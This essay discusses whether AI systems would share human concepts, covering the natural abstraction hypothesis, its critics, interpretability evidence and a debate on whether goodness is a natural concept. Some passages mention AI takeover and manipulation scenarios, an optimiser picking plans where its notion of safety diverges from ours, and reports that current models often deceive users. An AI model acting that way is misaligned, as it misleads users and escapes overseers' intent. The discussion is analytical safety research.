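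They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the full record of either batch as his concept, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her concept can be recovered from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The same reasoning might apply to a kind of animal. If two people have each met many dogs, either could tell us what dogs are generally like. Once we know that, we learn little more about the dogs one person has met by hearing about the dogs the other has met.

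### What the proof leaves open

A system may be able to translate a concept without using it. Bob, for example, might store his ten tosses and never think about bias. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that convergence was not their main subject, but they give an intuitive reason to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two parts of the world. A system that has to predict one part from the other, and can carry only limited information between them, should therefore tend to use that summary.

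This reason also depends on a bottleneck, but here it is the limit on how much a single mind can process. An AI system can avoid the limit on teaching and still have this one. The case for convergence doesn't depend on human teaching, but it would be weaker for a system with almost unlimited memory and computing power.

The proof also has conditions that may not hold. Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they see into parts. A natural latent has to exist, and Wentworth and Lorell note that sometimes none does.

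Continuous quantities raise a further problem. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin that could have any bias from 0% to 100%. If someone tosses it 1,000 times and then another 1,000, the side that comes up more often in one batch almost always does so in the other, with only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. But "favours heads" is not a natural latent, because it doesn't explain the whole connection between the batches. Coins that land heads 55% and 95% of the time both favour heads, but we would expect very different second batches from them. We could tell just as easily from either batch whether a coin "lands heads more than 60% of the time", so there is no particular reason to draw the line at 50%.

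The same is true of colour. Wentworth and Lorell point out that any small patch in a picture of a bike can reveal the bike's colour. But the patches share a particular shade, and the word "blue" doesn't specify which shade of blue. An AI that kept track of the shade would have enough information to apply the word "blue" once someone showed it where the boundary was. The proof gives no reason to expect the AI to draw that boundary itself.

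### Similar minds or a structured world?

One critic on LessWrong argues that minds converge on similar concepts because they are alike, and that this requires similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, however capable it is. The critic warns that if the hypothesis has to include all four conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds will have identical concepts.

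To isolate the effect of goals, the critic imagines two systems with the same senses and the same limits on memory. They play a game on a grid of 36 squares, which they can turn black or white. One system scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so it will need the concept of a top half. The other scores points for making the middle 16 squares black and the 20 around the edge white, so it will need the concept of a middle.

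A defender replied that if both systems played on the same grid, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would learn the other's concepts too. This reply applies only to systems that interact, but that includes any AI that deals with people.

The grid is also an easy case for the critic, because the colours start out random. A player can't predict one square's colour from another's, so the systems have no structure to find and only their goals can determine how they divide the grid. When Perfors and Navarro's squares were evenly spaced in size and shade, neither property dominated people's words either. A harder test would start with a grid where, for example, all the squares in the left half always had the same colour. If both systems learned the concept of a left half despite their different goals, the shared concept would come from the structure of the world.

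*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, takes a position between these two. It argues that minds arrive at the same concepts when they learn from similar surroundings under similar pressures, much as convergent evolution gave sharks and dolphins similar bodies. These animals are only distantly related, but both had to move quickly through water. Some of the pressures on minds are nearly universal, since computation always takes resources and a good summary saves effort. But similar results can depend on a shared starting point. Sharks and dolphins both have backbones, whereas squid hunt in the same sea without one and look quite different.

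The essay's author expects visiting aliens to know arithmetic and geometry and to think in terms of objects and causes. If they were about our size and did similar things, they might also have concepts like liquids, containers, paths and tools. Only aliens who studied Earth or learned from human data would be likely to share our concepts of apples, money and promises.

One reader who works on natural abstractions replied by asking how the two hypotheses differ. The reader argued that if the only pressures minds need to share are to predict well and to use few resources, almost every capable mind will face them, and the concepts will be as natural as Wentworth's hypothesis requires. The reader accepted that this hypothesis would be much weaker if minds had to share more than those two pressures.

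According to the essay, image classifiers show that predicting well with limited resources is not enough to produce human visual categories, because adversarial images can fool them even though they agree with people about ordinary pictures. Wentworth could reply that these networks were not very capable, or that natural concepts only have to match approximately. But approximate agreement gives much less reason for confidence when a system searches for extreme cases.

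It is hard to choose between these views using current AI systems, because most are neural networks trained on human text or photographs. Their agreement could come from the world or from what they have in common. AISafety.info also points out that we have no data on systems that surpass people in general.

### Would a solitary mind think in terms of objects?

Besides selecting simple categories, communication may have shaped human concepts in a deeper way. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post about how children learn words suggested that people may describe the world from no particular point of view because such descriptions help them talk to one another. Two people who see a cup from different angles can discuss it much more easily as "the cup" than by describing what each of them sees. A machine built only to predict its own camera images would have no such reason to represent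 the cup separately from its view of it.

If this is right, an AI that never had to communicate could differ from us even in basic concepts like "object". Wentworth replied that he had not considered the idea, but thought that concepts that can't be shared might not be much use even to a solitary learner.

There is good reason to think he is right about objects. A system that stored how each of ten objects looks from each of 100 positions would need 1,000 views. If it stored the objects and positions separately, it would need only 110 descriptions and some rules for combining them. It could also predict how a new object would look from any of the 100 positions. A mind that moves around could therefore come to separate objects from its view of them simply because doing so is simpler. The commenter's suggestion is more convincing for concepts such as "promise" and "polite", which have little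 use outside a community.

### Four kinds of concept

The three views differ more about some kinds of concept than others. This table shows what each view seems to imply for an AI that did not learn from people. The views' defenders have not made all of these predictions themselves.

| Kind of concept | Natural abstraction | Convergent abstraction | Similar observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical objects | Most capable minds share them | Minds of similar size with similar tasks share them, but the edges may differ | Minds share them only if their senses and goals are alike |
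| Divisions of a continuum, such as colour | Minds share the continuum but may divide it differently | Boundaries match if senses and uses match | Boundaries depend on the observer |
| Social and moral concepts | A mind learns those it needs to predict people | Agreement may be partial and easy to break | Minds with different social lives have different concepts |
| One's own effort and limits | Little reason to expect a match | A match only if the limits are similar | Different limits lead to different concepts |

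If lacking the bottleneck were enough to make AI concepts diverge from human ones, they would differ in all four rows, and most where human teaching had mattered most. This is least plausible for physical objects. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone, says he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI.

He made that remark in 2024, in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post in which Wentworth tried to identify their main disagreement. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to match ours best when they only help to predict the natural world. He expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for concepts that depend on the mind that uses them. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like human effort, so it might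 lack this concept and instead sort problems by how well each of seven types of method works on them. But he added that the concept may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart.

Griffiths's account of human limits supports Yudkowsky's point. People find things hard because they have little time, memory and experience, whereas a machine might keep track of its electricity use or its number of processors.

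However, an AI can have a concept of human effort without feeling anything similar. To predict which questions students will get wrong, it has to represent what students find difficult. One reader argued similarly that people's values depend on what goes on inside them, but so does their behaviour, so an AI that predicts behaviour well should represent those values somewhere. The case is stronger for language models, because the text they are trained on is full of people calling things easy or hard.

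Researchers could test whether a model applies the human concept of difficulty to its own work. They could find the internal activity that tracks which problems people find hard, then check whether it also predicts which problems the model will fail. If different activity predicted the model's failures, the model would represent the human concept of difficulty but use another one for its own work.

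Social concepts combine facts about the world with facts about people. After a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that a couple was never married, while a lawyer says they were. No physical measurement would settle the matter. But an AI has to understand both concepts of marriage to predict what the priest and the lawyer will say.

Current models seem to match people better on the social side of abstract words than on the emotional side. In the experiment where models listed what came to mind for words like "justice", Chlapanis and colleagues also compared each type of answer separately. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation with people was 0.36 to 0.40 for social answers and 0.16 to 0.26 for emotions and other inner states. These are all low compared with the correlation of about 0.97 between groups of people. The difference between social and emotional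 answers fits the idea that concepts tied to people's bodies and feelings are harder to share, though it could also reflect how developers train chatbots to talk about emotions.

### Reading an AI's concepts and giving it goals

Researchers who look inside a model usually hope to find concepts they recognise. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, that hope is reasonable even for systems much more capable than people. If the hypothesis is badly wrong, Wentworth expects such research to produce only rough correlations that fail in new situations. He thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right that it is badly wrong, and that if so, human extinction is very likely.

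Some evidence suggests that researchers can find human-like concepts even in models whose answers differ from ours. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 3 models and found features whose activity tracked people's ratings of words, such as how social a word is. Strengthening these features made the models list more properties of the corresponding type, so the models contained usable information about these dimensions. However, the features might not keep tracking the human concepts in unfamiliar cases, and researchers who search only for human concepts could miss others that the model uses.

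Whether an AI shares human concepts also affects how easily people can specify goals for it, because people state their goals in those concepts. Suppose people want an AI to pursue a goal that takes 20 bits to specify in the AI's own concepts. In principle, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could pick it out. If the goal takes a million bits, people would have to supply at least a million answers. The transmission bottleneck therefore returns when people teach an AI what they want, because they can give it only a limited number of examples, and the AI's own biases determine how it fills in the rest.

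A close match may still not be enough. Suppose an AI's concept of a safe plan agrees with ours for 99.9% of plans. Someone who tried a few plans at random would probably not notice a difference. But a million plans would include a thousand on which the two concepts disagree, and an AI that searched all million for the highest score would choose one of that thousand if it scored best. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this worry about moral concepts: a model's idea of goodness might agree with ours in almost every ordinary case but differ from ours once a powerful system optimises for it.

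One reader of Wentworth's post replied that an AI with completely alien concepts would be less dangerous than it sounds, because it couldn't understand our physics books or manipulate us and would have to rediscover science slowly through its own experiments. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could share none of our concepts and still quickly take over, but it is less reassuring about an AI that shares our concepts of electrons and persuasion but not our concept of harm.

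Even a perfect match would not make an AI safe, because an AI can understand what people value without valuing it. *Convergence of abstractions* describes a plan to find a model's representation of human values and build a system that pursues whatever it represents, but says this would be far from sufficient. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about the second step, because he doubts that current training methods can reliably give an AI any goal its builders choose. Wentworth replied that he shares this doubt, and he hopes to set an AI's goals by working directly on its internal concepts.

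### Is goodness a natural concept?

The most recent arguments are about morality. In the 2026 debate *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that the best language models have come to understand a natural concept of goodness and are no longer just copying human opinions. He places the change between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way for an AI to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, which also improves its moral concepts.

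Davidad's view of the danger from AI has changed a lot. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes him as someone who understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone and had one of the most complete plans for dealing with them. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad now thinks language models scaled up to superintelligence would be unlikely to kill everyone.

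His opponent in the debate argues that neither people nor models have found a natural concept of goodness. If they had, they should be able to agree on a definition and settle some long-standing disputes, such as those over abortion and prisons. Integrals, by contrast, have an agreed definition and well-known methods. Davidad replies that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined integrals, so the lack of a definition doesn't show that there is nothing to define.

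Davidad and his opponent agree that current models often deceive their users. Davidad compares the models to a student who has understood calculus but still makes mistakes in exams, and he blames some of the deception on how developers train models to write code. His opponent thinks the deception shows that the models can describe good behaviour without having the concept that would produce it. Davidad's comparison is fair for isolated mistakes, but it would be more convincing if the models deceived people less often as they became more capable.

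Davidad's evidence is also hard for others to check. He says his confidence returned largely through talking to language models about the subject. Models adapt to the user, so his opponent worries that long conversations with them tend to confirm what someone already believes. And because the models learned from human moral writing, their agreement with human morality doesn't show that a mind that hadn't learned from that writing would reach the same view.

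Others doubt that even a very capable mind would do so. One reader of the essay on convergent abstractions suggested that human morality suits intelligent primates who cooperate with many non-relatives, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might have a different idea of what is good. Another replied that this confuses instincts with concepts. People understand both selfishness and selflessness without being wholly either, so the insects might understand human goodness without caring about it.

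Researchers could get better evidence by training separate models on writing from societies with different moral traditions. If the models agreed with one another more than the societies did, and agreed more as they became more capable, that would support davidad's view. Researchers would also need to look for cases where the models disagreed, because his critics expect concepts to match only in familiar cases.
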